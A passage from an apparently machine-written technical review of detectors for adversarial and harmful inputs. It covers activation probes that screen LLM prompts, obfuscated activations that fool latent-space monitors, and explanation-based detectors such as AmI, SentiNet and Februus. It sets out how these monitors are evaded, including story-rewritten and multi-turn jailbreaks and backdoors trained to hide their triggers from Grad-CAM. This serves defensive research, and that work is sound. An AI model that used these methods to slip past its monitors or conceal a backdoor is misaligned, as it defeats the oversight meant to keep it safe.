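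$$s = \max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

The actual probe first passes the activations through a small neural network and then uses ten sets of weights and scores, so it is no longer linear. The "attention probe" in the next table uses similar weights but averages over the whole prompt. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompts.

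| Detector | Long ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Highest token scores | 7.76% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
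| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The selected probe largely solved the problem of length without being trained on any long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. An automated search over about 2,500 designs, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, also found probes that rely on the highest scores.

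Changes in the kind of prompt were harder to handle. The selected probe missed a quarter of the conversations that became malicious over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the attacks in the last column, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. It wrongly flagged 6.71% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 0.7% of short prompts on other subjects. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labels in their data are wrong, but still conclude that none of their detectors is close to solving the task.

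The paper's summary measure makes the probes look better than these figures do. It counts a false alarm on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. On that measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper says that another version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but its table gives that version an error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro.

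Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's. It lets through prompts with low probe scores, immediately flags those with high scores, and uses the language model to judge only the uncertain cases between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

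### Later tests and deployments

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) later tested both companies' designs on open models. It found that the probes often relied on a few suspicious words, so a biologist's legitimate question could cause an alarm. Adding harmless technical conversations to the training data had not been enough to prevent this. The test is only partly independent, because Cunningham and others at Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

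He and colleagues changed how the probe combines evidence. During training, it averages the eight most suspicious 16-token windows, so an alarm depends on several windows. An extra penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless conversations. In tests on weapons-related conversations, this closed 31.2% of the gap between the old probe's AUROC of 97.40% and a perfect score, which would bring it to about 98.2%. The improvement was much larger at low false positive rates. At a rate of 1%, the share of attacks caught rose by 35.55%. On more general conversations with serious consequences, however, the new probe did slightly worse than the best alternative.

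The same paper gives some evidence that activations can reveal content hidden in the text. He and colleagues tested models that had been trained to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. Probes built for the original models still separated harmful from harmless conversations without retraining, with an AUROC of nearly 99%.

Anthropic has since accepted more false alarms where it considers the danger greater. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, about a language model from 2026, Anthropic says it set the safety classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, because classifiers miss some dangerous content and users can sometimes trick them. In a later post on the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes these classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model, but doesn't say whether they read activations. The low refusal rate in the earlier paper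 thus depended partly on the chosen threshold, and a company can choose a different one for another model or subject.

### Harmful output with ordinary activations

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a language model can produce harmful output while its activations look ordinary to a monitor. This counts against Anthropic's claim, at least as a general rule, that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output.

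The practical risk depends on what an attacker can learn about the monitor. In Bailey and colleagues' tests of jailbreaks built to evade a monitor, the attackers could at least see its scores. A customer of a commercial chatbot normally sees only the reply or refusal, and a refusal does not necessarily reveal which safeguard caused it. Anthropic's red-teamers had the same outside view, so their results are more relevant to attacks by ordinary customers than an experiment in which attackers can see the monitor's scores. But their results cover only the attacks they tried. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade of two classifiers, using considerable effort and automated tools.

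Hiding the monitor's parameters also gives limited protection if attackers can study a similar monitor, as with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner re-tested. The parameters could also leak. Still, most users who try a jailbreak will not have designed it to evade an activation monitor. Bailey and colleagues found that their better probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks.

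Additional layers can catch missed attacks only if they examine what the first layer lets through. In Anthropic's cascade, the second classifier receives only the conversations that the probe escalates, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. The probe's low threshold makes misses less likely, but catching the rest requires safeguards that don't depend on the probe. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, access controls and offline monitoring alongside the classifiers. If a probe missed 10% of attacks, the model itself failed to refuse 10%, and these failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. The real figure could be higher, because an attack that defeats one may well help to defeat the other.

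An attack that passes every layer may still give the attacker a poor answer. When Bailey and colleagues had a model write database queries while evading a monitor for such code, more of its queries were wrong.

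## Detectors that read explanations: Attacks Meet Interpretability and its successors

Several groups have built detectors on the theory that when an attack changes a model's output, the explanation of that output should look wrong too. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, AmI, which detects adversarial inputs to face recognition models.

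"Attacks Meet Interpretability" starts from the idea that a face-recognition model should identify people by features humans can see, such as the eyes and nose. In one of the paper's examples, a barely altered photograph of the actress Isla Fisher makes the model output the name of the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth are almost unchanged, so the model must be responding to something else. The paper's detector, AmI, amplifies the neurons tied to visible features, weakens the others, and checks whether the model still names the same person.

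### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues worked with VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, and four features: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. Software outlined the features in ten photographs and people labelled them. The researchers then used two tests to pick out the neurons for each feature.

To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues first pasted other people's noses onto a photograph and recorded how much each neuron's value changed. Then they did the reverse, copying the original nose onto other people's faces. Call the two changes $\Delta_{\text{swap}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$. A neuron counts as a "witness" for the nose if, compared with the other neurons in its layer,

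$$\Delta_{\text{swap}} > \text{median} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{keep}} \le \text{median}$$

The second condition removes neurons that react to any change in the picture. A neuron that responds to skin tone might change when a face gets a new nose, but it would also change when the old nose moves to a different face. The layers of VGG-Face have between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but no layer had as many as 20 that qualified as witnesses for any feature.

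To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from them alone whether a picture contained a given feature. It was right 93.5% to 99% of the time on pictures from the collection used to find the witnesses, and did better than a classifier using a whole layer of 4,096 neurons. The witnesses are clearly related to noses and mouths. But the check did not measure the kind of nose, which is what matters for identity. Tao and colleagues themselves argue elsewhere in the paper that people can't be told apart by whether a nose is present.

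### Comparing the original and altered models

AmI runs each photograph through the original network and through a copy that adjusts the neurons layer by layer. In the copy, a witness with value $v$ becomes

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v$$

and any other neuron whose value exceeds the witnesses' average $\mu$ becomes

$$v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}\,v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values in that layer, and $\min$ is evidently the lowest of those values. Tao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1.15, $\beta$ to 60 and $\alpha$ to 100. With these settings, a witness value three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20%, and a non-witness value three standard deviations above the average shrinks by 3%. The copy also trims the edges of some feature maps and stretches what remains back to full size, to disturb any faint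 pattern an attack relies on.

AmI flags the photograph if the two networks identify different people. It needs no examples of attacks, so it is not a known-attack detector. It is closest to the activation detectors, but it alters activations rather than measuring how unusual they are. It uses an explanation only once, in advance, to choose which neurons to rely on.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked images for each setting. AmI caught 94% on average, ranging from 85% for printed-style spectacle frames to 100% for one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs, and 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a separate collection. Feature squeezing, another detector, simplifies the colours, smooths the image and checks whether the output changes. It caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%. At AmI's error rates, if one photograph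 in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

In the same experiments, when Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for one feature, detection hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose from 9.91% to between 18% and 27%, depending on the feature. They concluded from the detection results that AmI was robust to the choice of witnesses, and did not address the increase in false positives.

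### Carlini's re-test

The abstract of Carlini (2019), *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reads in full, "No." Carlini picked a wrong identity at random and, ignoring AmI, altered the photograph until the original network output that identity with high confidence. He then ran the result through AmI and started again if AmI's two networks disagreed. He eventually succeeded every time, so AmI's true positive rate was 0%, below its false positive rate.

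The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, and AmI would have caught about 97% of single attempts. Carlini's result is therefore compatible with the 94% detection rate that Tao and colleagues reported for single attempts, since he tested whether AmI stops an attacker who keeps trying.

Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. He made the images without using AmI, but he did use it to select them. To do the same, a real attacker would need a copy of AmI or some way to tell when it had raised an alarm, and 25 rejected photographs might attract attention. The attack also does not show that someone could pass for a chosen person, since the identity was random each time. Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks to be far more efficient, but did not build one.

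He also complained that the original paper doesn't specify what AmI is supposed to withstand, since it neither describes the attacker nor limits the size of the perturbation. Tao and colleagues told him privately that they had meant a limit of 0.01 for each pixel, a third of what most researchers allow. The original tests included patches and spectacle frames, which can't stay within that limit. Carlini's attack stayed within it and still defeated AmI. He urged researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence.

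### How much depends on one setting

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with the published code and data. (Qian Ma is not the Ma who led the work on NIC.) They could not reproduce the original detection rates with $\beta$ at its published value of 60, but they matched those rates exactly by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack. In the table, "first" means that the attacker targeted the first identity in the network's list, and "next" means the one after the correct identity.

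| Attack | Tao and colleagues | Re-test, β = 60 | β that matches the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Spectacle frames, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Spectacle frames, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. The witness that grew by 20% at the published setting would grow by 46% with $\beta$ at 8 and by 60% with $\beta$ at 5. The altered network then differs more from the original, so the two disagree more often on all kinds of input.

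Ma and Ye conclude that the published rates came from tuning. That they could match those rates is weak evidence of this, because $\beta$ affects the detection rate so much that adjusting it can reproduce almost any figure. But the failure at $\beta = 60$ is still damaging, and a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose $\beta$ to suit it.

They then turned to Carlini's attack. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, had already objected that Carlini counted only the attacks AmI missed, and claimed that AmI could detect them all with another setting. The 2025 paper repeats the experiment with $\beta$ at 5 and gives the full counts:

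| Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network right, AmI silent | 4,241 | 437 |
| Network right, AmI raises alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Network wrong, AmI raises alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| Network wrong, AmI silent | 3 | 0 |

With $\beta$ set to 5, AmI flagged every image that fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the network had classified correctly. These were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so 92% is not an ordinary false positive rate. Still, a detector that flags nearly everything is useless, so this setting does not answer Carlini's criticism of AmI.

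The counts are also odd, because changing $\beta$ affects only the altered network, yet the original network was wrong on 13 images in one column and 1,320 in the other. The columns cover different numbers of images (4,264 and 6,705), and Ma and Ye say only that 4,264 of the attacks "were carried out successfully" at the first setting.

The objection about missed attacks is also weak. An attacker needs only the images that get past the detector, so Carlini was right to count those. Ma and Ye also say that Tao and colleagues tested AmI only on attacked images, but the original paper reports two false positive rates.

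Ma and Ye report that AmI's results changed with the operating system and with the software library used to run the network. This finding rests on four to six images per set-up, and some of the differences arose before AmI was applied, because the original network gave different answers in different libraries. The operating system labels may also be wrong, since the 2025 paper lists under Linux what appear to be the same results that the 2023 paper lists under Windows.

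### Classifying the explanation itself

Other detectors compute an explanation for each incoming image and judge whether it looks normal. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, used a version of integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline image $b$, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has moved:

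$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \partial_i f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{K}(x-b)\big)$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $K$ is the number of points along the path.

They noticed that the scores were generally larger for clean images than for attacked ones, as if the network had less evidence for its wrong answers. They trained simple classifiers on the scores from 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. The best classifier was 99.81% accurate on attacks that aimed for any wrong class and 99.87% accurate on attacks that aimed for the network's second choice.

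All of these attacks were versions of the basic iterative method, and the detector was trained on examples of them, so it is a known-attack detector. The experiment did not test it against other methods or against an attacker who knows about it. The changes to the images may also have been unusually large. Saito and Wang set the attacks' size parameter to 0.1 without giving the scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a single step could change each colour value by three times the total that many other studies allow.

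Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested a wider range of attacks. They applied SHAP, which scores parts of an input by their average contribution, to the neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer instead of to the image's pixels. This gives each image a table with a score for every neuron and class, and a second network learns to recognize the tables that come from attacks. In their example, the classifier labels an attacked image of a car as a cat. The image's table keeps two of the five strong rows typical of cars and gains part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the attack changed the features that are easy to disturb and left the sturdier ones alone. They report an AUROC of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and high scores on attacks left out of training.

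There is less to this explanation than its name suggests. The score of class $j$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, $\sum_i w_{ji}h_i + b_j$. For a sum like that, with the neurons treated as independent, SHAP gives neuron $i$ the value

$$w_{ji}\,(h_i - \bar h_i)$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the neuron's average activation on a set of reference images. This is the activation itself, measured from its average and multiplied by a fixed weight. If SHAP explains the final probability instead, the formula is more complicated, but the result still depends on nothing except the activations and fixed quantities. The rescaling may make attacks easier to learn. It can't reveal anything that the activations don't contain, and an attacker who controls them controls the explanation too.

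*ML-LOO* (2019) reduces the explanation to a measure of spread. It scores each feature by how much the predicted class's probability changes when that feature alone is removed, then measures how widely the scores vary. They tend to vary more for attacked images. A detector can take the same measurement at several layers. It then has less to learn than a detector that uses the full table of scores, but an attacker can include a measure of spread in the attack's objective as easily as any other score.

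### Why an explanation can change while the output stays the same

These detectors need the explanation to follow the model's behaviour closely, but it can fail to do so even for a very simple function. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ outputs 1.00 at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, and its gradient there is $(1,0)$ because only a small change in the first number would alter the output. At $(0.99,\,1.00)$ the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0,1)$. Changing each number by just 0.01 has shifted all of the credit for the output from the first number to the second.

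Neural networks are full of such switches. The maximum is itself a small ReLU network, because $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$.

Averaging gradients does not necessarily help. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the path to $(1.00,\,0.99)$ stays on the side where the first number is larger, so integrated gradients gives $(1,0)$. At the other point it gives $(0,1)$. Exact Shapley values with the same baseline change much less, from $(0.505,\,0.495)$ at the first point to $(0.495,\,0.505)$ at the second, because they also count what each number would contribute alone. For large networks, though, the usual methods only approximate Shapley values.

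*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem in terms of curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. In the example, the surface where the output is 1 consists of two straight lines that meet in a corner at $(1,1)$. Moving along this surface from one point to the other never changes the output, but the gradient's direction turns by 90 degrees at the corner.

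To get a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which has a rounded bend where ReLU has a sharp one. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to AmI's.) Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length one, and $d(p,p_0)$ the distance between two inputs measured along the surface. Under mild conditions,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0) \le \beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

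where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Curvature is the rate at which the perpendicular turns. On a circle of radius 10, a walk of 0.01 turns it by less than a tenth of a degree, but on a circle of radius 0.01 the same walk turns it by 57 degrees. A larger $\beta$ brings softplus closer to ReLU and allows sharper bends.

The inequality is only an upper limit, so it shows that explanations can't move far where the surface is gentle, and not that they must move where it is sharp. The experiments fill that gap. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs to minimise

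$$\|h(x')-h^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $f$ the network's output. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients. The explanations came out close to the chosen targets, the changes were hard to see, and the classification stayed the same in every case. A photograph of a dog received the explanation of a cat. In another, the explanation spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

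As a remedy, they also propose computing the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network while leaving the classifier unchanged. In the example, with $\beta$ at 10, the gradient only moves from about $(0.525,\,0.475)$ to $(0.475,\,0.525)$. Smoothing recovered the original explanations of manipulated images. Explanations were still substantially harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted the smoothed version directly, though this does not guarantee that such attacks will fail.

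This attack needs the network's weights and a few thousand steps per image. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need only the predictions and explanations, and alter the image in one step. They find the class that the model considers second most likely, take a photograph that it assigns to that class with high confidence, and use the explanation of that photograph to pick its most important pixels. Then they blend those pixels faintly into the original image:

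$$x'_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i$$

where $\bar x$ is the second photograph and $\alpha$ lies between 0.03 and 0.15. With $\alpha$ at 0.06, a colour value of 200 blended with one of 100 becomes 194. On two ImageNet classifiers, this changed the explanations far more than random noise did, without much effect on the model's confidence. One of the three methods attacked was an approximation to Shapley values. The altered images were slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones, so a small part of the advantage may come from a larger change.

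Pesce and colleagues can't choose what the new explanation will look like, and their method requires access to explanations, which an operator could keep private. More importantly for a detector, neither they nor Dombrowski and colleagues make the classifier wrong, whereas evading detection requires a wrong output with an ordinary explanation. Their attacks could instead cause false alarms on harmless images, and an attacker might do that deliberately until the operator began ignoring the alarms.

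### A wrong output with a normal explanation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that this is possible. Their attacker knows the classifier and the explanation method completely and solves

$$\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{class}}\big(f(x'),c\big) + \lambda\,\big\|g(x')-m\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $c$ is the attacker's class, $g(x')$ is the explanation, and $m$ is the explanation the attacker wants, usually that of the clean image. The search begins with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack and then works on both goals. Since ReLU gives no usable gradient for an explanation that is itself a gradient, they substitute a smooth function while searching.

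They attacked two ImageNet classifiers and four explanation methods, using 1,000 photographs that each classifier had labeled correctly. The methods were gradient saliency; class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM; a separate network trained to draw the heatmap; and a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class much less likely.

The attack produced the chosen class in 100% of cases for three of the methods and in 96% to 98% for the fourth, with average confidence of at least 0.98. These rates measure only classification. Zhang and colleagues measured the explanations separately, by dividing the area shared by the clean and attacked heatmaps by the total area they cover. The average was above 0.5, their criterion for a plausible explanation, for every method, and above 0.9 for the trained network. They don't report how often the attack met both goals on the same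 image.

They repeated the attack on a model for recognising skin diseases, with similar results. This is more worrying for systems that show explanations to people, because anyone can see that an elephant labelled as a ping-pong ball is a mistake, whatever the heatmap looks like, but a patient can't check a diagnosis that way. For this reason, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that an attack on an explained model has to be judged by who will look at it and what they know.

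A trained detector might still flag a heatmap that looks normal to a person. Zhang and colleagues did not test a detector that classifies explanations, such as Saito and Wang's, but they did test feature squeezing. One of its settings caught about 99% of their basic attacks. After they added a term for the squeezed image to the attack's objective, that setting caught between 3% and 17%. The natural way to attack an explanation detector would be to add its score to the objective too.

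To find out why the attack works, Zhang and colleagues chose targets unrelated to the picture: a random rectangle or circle for the heatmap and a random class for the output. The attack still produced the chosen class at least 99% of the time. With class activation mapping, the resulting heatmaps differed from the random target by 0.04 on average, and from the clean image's heatmap by 0.50. They also made the classifier assign an image to one class while giving it the heatmap of a photograph from another. An attacker can evidently control the output and the explanation separately.

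They call this the gap between prediction and interpretation, and suspect that it exists because each method captures only one aspect of what the network does. The gradient in the $\max$ example fits both this explanation and the one about curvature. It correctly shows that only the first number matters at that exact point, but doesn't show that the second is almost as large.

For integrated gradients the two goals conflict to some extent. If the clean image serves as the baseline, the scores must add up to the change in output, so

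$$f(x')-f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x') \;\le\; \sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x')\big|$$

and a large change in output requires a large total change in the explanation. But the total can be spread thinly. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so even a change from 0 to 1 in the probability of a class could move each score by less than 0.00001.

A detector could use several explanation methods at once if each misses something different. An attack built for one method seldom produced a convincing heatmap with another. For example, when Zhang and colleagues targeted the region-removal method, the trained-network method produced a heatmap further from normal than it did after an attack that ignored explanations. They warn that an attacker could add a term to the attack's objective for every method in the set, but they left testing such attacks against a combined detector to later work.

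Their other remedy was to train the explanation method on these attacks. This worked for the network that draws heatmaps, whose explanations of attacked images again looked clearly different from those of clean ones. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM have no weights of their own to retrain, because their heatmaps come directly from the classifier. Changing how they respond means changing the classifier, which both a defender and a dishonest supplier can do.

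## Models trained to give innocent explanations: the re-test of SentiNet

Whoever trains a model also influences its heatmaps. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) used this influence in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* to build backdoors that Grad-CAM does not reveal. They then tested these backdoors on SentiNet and Februus, which both use Grad-CAM to find the trigger.

### A backdoor that leaves the heatmap alone

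The attacker in this study controls the whole training process. The attacker could be a company that trains models for customers, or an intruder who replaces a finished model with a manipulated one. The customer receives a network of the usual design, and only its weights differ from those of an unmanipulated one. The attacker then only has to put the trigger into an image.

With an ordinary backdoor, the heatmap usually highlights the trigger, because the model responds to it. Noppel and colleagues wanted the trigger to change the class but leave the image's heatmap as it would be without the trigger. They call this a full disguise. Images without the trigger should get their normal class and heatmap.

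The experiment used CIFAR-10, with a white square in a black border as the trigger. The square was 4 pixels wide on an image 32 pixels wide, so it covered 1.6% of the picture. The original classifier was 91.9% accurate. A version with a backdoor disguised from Grad-CAM was 91.2% accurate on ordinary images and classified almost every image with the square as an automobile. In one example, it classified a dog as an automobile while the heatmap still highlighted the dog's head. A customer who tried this model on clean photographs would find good accuracy and sensible heatmaps.

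Training can also produce heatmaps unrelated to the picture. One model produced a heatmap shaped like a square, a triangle, a circle or a cross, depending on which of four triggers the image contained, and still classified about 87% of the images with triggers correctly. In another experiment, the trigger produced a blurry, random-looking heatmap, which might lead an analyst to think the explanation method had failed and the image could be ignored.

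### Pasting the wrong region

When the disguised model labels the dog "automobile", SentiNet cuts out the dog's head because Grad-CAM highlights it. Pasting the head onto other pictures is unlikely to make the model label them "automobile", so the region looks harmless. SentiNet never tests the trigger, because it lies outside the region that was cut out.

The table compares an ordinary backdoor with the disguised one. The first row uses SentiNet's usual threshold of 15%. The second row covers five thresholds from 15% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%.

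| Measurement | Ordinary backdoor | Disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between mask and trigger, from 0 to 1 | 0.653 | close to 0 |
| Accuracy in separating attacked from clean inputs | at least 97% | at most 66.4% |
| Attacks that still worked after Februus | 6.6% | 100% |
| Accuracy on clean images after Februus | 84.8% | 82.8–83.4% |

An accuracy of 66.4% would mean missing about a third of attacks and flagging about a third of clean images, if errors were equally common in both. The test also favoured the defender, because SentiNet learns its boundary from clean inputs alone, whereas Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, so it could use any difference between them.

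Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), gives slightly different figures for the same experiment: an overlap of 0.71 for the ordinary backdoor and at most 0.01 for the disguised one, and a separation accuracy of at most 65%. The separation test used 80 inputs, so 65% means 52 right answers, where guessing would give about 40. The disguised backdoor may leave a faint trace in SentiNet's measurements, but 80 inputs are too few to establish how strong it is.

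Februus fails for the same reason. It removes the dog's head, paints in a replacement and passes the image on with the trigger intact. The operator loses about eight points of accuracy on clean images and gets no protection. Februus also did worse here against the ordinary backdoor than in its original tests, where at most 0.25% of attacks survived and accuracy fell by less than two points. Noppel notes that the size of the cut is hard to choose without knowing the trigger. Better tuning might have helped against the ordinary backdoor, but it would hardly help against a trigger that the heatmap doesn't highlight.

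### Why the original tests did not reveal the problem

Chou and colleagues had already attacked SentiNet's heatmaps, and their best patches both fooled the classifier and stayed hidden only about 10% of the time. Those patches had to work on an ImageNet classifier that had not been tampered with, and the attacker could change nothing outside a small region of the image. The two results are compatible because an attacker who trains the model can change how the heatmap responds to the trigger.

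The re-test still contradicts a claim by Chou and colleagues, because their threat model allowed for compromised models. SentiNet caught most attacks on the two backdoored models they tested, but nobody had built those backdoors to hide from Grad-CAM. A detector for compromised models has to work even when the model's supplier knows how the detector finds the trigger.

Doan and colleagues did test Februus against such a supplier, and concluded that misleading the heatmap unavoidably damages the model and its backdoor. But the disguised models lost less than one point of accuracy, and their triggers worked almost every time. The two tests used different images and networks, but the trade-off now looks like a weakness of the particular attack Doan and colleagues tried. Noppel reports that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had also proposed a backdoor for evading SentiNet by 2021.

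### Misleading a malware analyst

Noppel and colleagues also attacked a classifier of Android apps. The classifier describes each app by features such as the permissions it requests, the functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The explanation ranks these features by influence, and a human analyst reads the top ten.

The attacker chose a false explanation made up of the ten features most common in harmless apps. With a full disguise, a malicious app would be classified as harmless while its explanation still listed suspicious behaviour, and the analyst would see the contradiction. The trigger was a set of web addresses in the app, which don't affect how it runs.

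If $A$ is the list that the model produces and $B$ is the list that the attacker wants, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{10}$$

With the trigger, the classifier labeled every malicious app harmless (an attack success of 1.000) and the overlap was 0.999, both averaged over ten repetitions. Without the trigger, about nine of the top ten features matched those in the original model's explanations.

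The manipulated classifier was slightly easier to notice than its overall score suggests. That score, which balances missed malware against false alarms, only fell from 0.679 to 0.672. But the classifier caught 81% of malicious apps, up from 70%, and 57.4% of its alarms were real, down from 65.9%. Together these averages imply about two-thirds more false alarms. The paper says that the manipulated model tends to call apps harmless, but these numbers imply the opposite. A customer might notice the change if they had an unmanipulated classifier for comparison, but probably wouldn't if they had only the supplied model.

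### Patches that avoid an honest model's heatmap

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) tests Grad-CAM by trying to hide a patch from it without changing the model. An attacker who can change only the pixels in a patch must have caused the wrong answer with those pixels, so a heatmap that highlights another part of the image has missed the cause.

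If $G_{ij}$ is the heatmap and the mask $m_{ij}$ is one inside the patch and zero outside, the share of the heatmap that falls on the patch is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,G_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

Subramanya and colleagues ran the test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the patch in the top left corner, away from the main object in most pictures. The patch covered 8.2% of each picture, so a completely even heatmap would score 8.2%.

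| Patch | Attacker's aim | Heatmap on the patch | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One chosen class | 76.26% | 99.98% |
| Hidden | One chosen class | 6.80% | 77.88% |
| Ordinary | Any wrong class | 50.87% | 99.94% |
| Hidden | Any wrong class | 2.61% | 99.95% |

Hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate by 22 points when the model had to output a particular class, but did not lower it when any wrong class would do. One likely reason the patch can be hidden is that each cell of a late layer depends on a large part of the image, so a patch in the corner can alter activations, and with them the heatmap, well outside its own borders.

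These results are much better for the attacker than the 10% that Chou and colleagues found, but each patch in the table was made for one photograph, whereas they tried every patch on 100. SentiNet would probably pass a single-image patch even if Grad-CAM found it. A patch that stays hidden and also works on other images would be a more serious threat. Subramanya and colleagues describe how to optimise patches over many images at once, and report that the results carry over to images not used in the optimisation.

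A small share of the heatmap doesn't guarantee that a patch evades SentiNet. A patch with 6.8% of the heat on 8.2% of the area is only slightly cooler than the picture's average, so SentiNet's low threshold might still include it in the mask. But the mask might then also include much of the rest of the picture, and the noise control would make the attack look like a large harmless object. The experiment is good evidence that an effective patch need not stand out in a heatmap, but weaker evidence that SentiNet fails on models that haven't been trained to give innocent explanations.

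### Whether explanations make a detector easier to defeat

Every detector gives the attacker a second target besides the classifier, so the fact that an explanation does too is not a reason to rule out explanations in detectors.

The argument is stronger if an attacker can defeat the detector without knowing that it exists. The disguised backdoor kept Grad-CAM's heatmaps normal, which would also help fool a person looking at them. That alone defeated both SentiNet, which tests the highlighted region, and Februus, which repaints it. By contrast, an attacker has to target the specific design of a trapdoor or a secret-key test to evade it.

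People may also want to forge explanations for reasons unrelated to detectors. Noppel and colleagues cite work by Dimanov and colleagues, who trained models to give sex, race or skin colour low scores in the explanation while keeping nearly the same predictions. A company could use this to hide discrimination. Attackers of explanation-based detectors can draw on this research, just as attackers of the first adversarial-image detectors could use existing attacks.

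The third argument, that a wrong heatmap disables every later step, applies fully to SentiNet and Februus, which examine only the region the heatmap highlights. It doesn't apply in the same way to detectors that classify the whole explanation, or to AmI, which uses explanations in advance to choose neurons.

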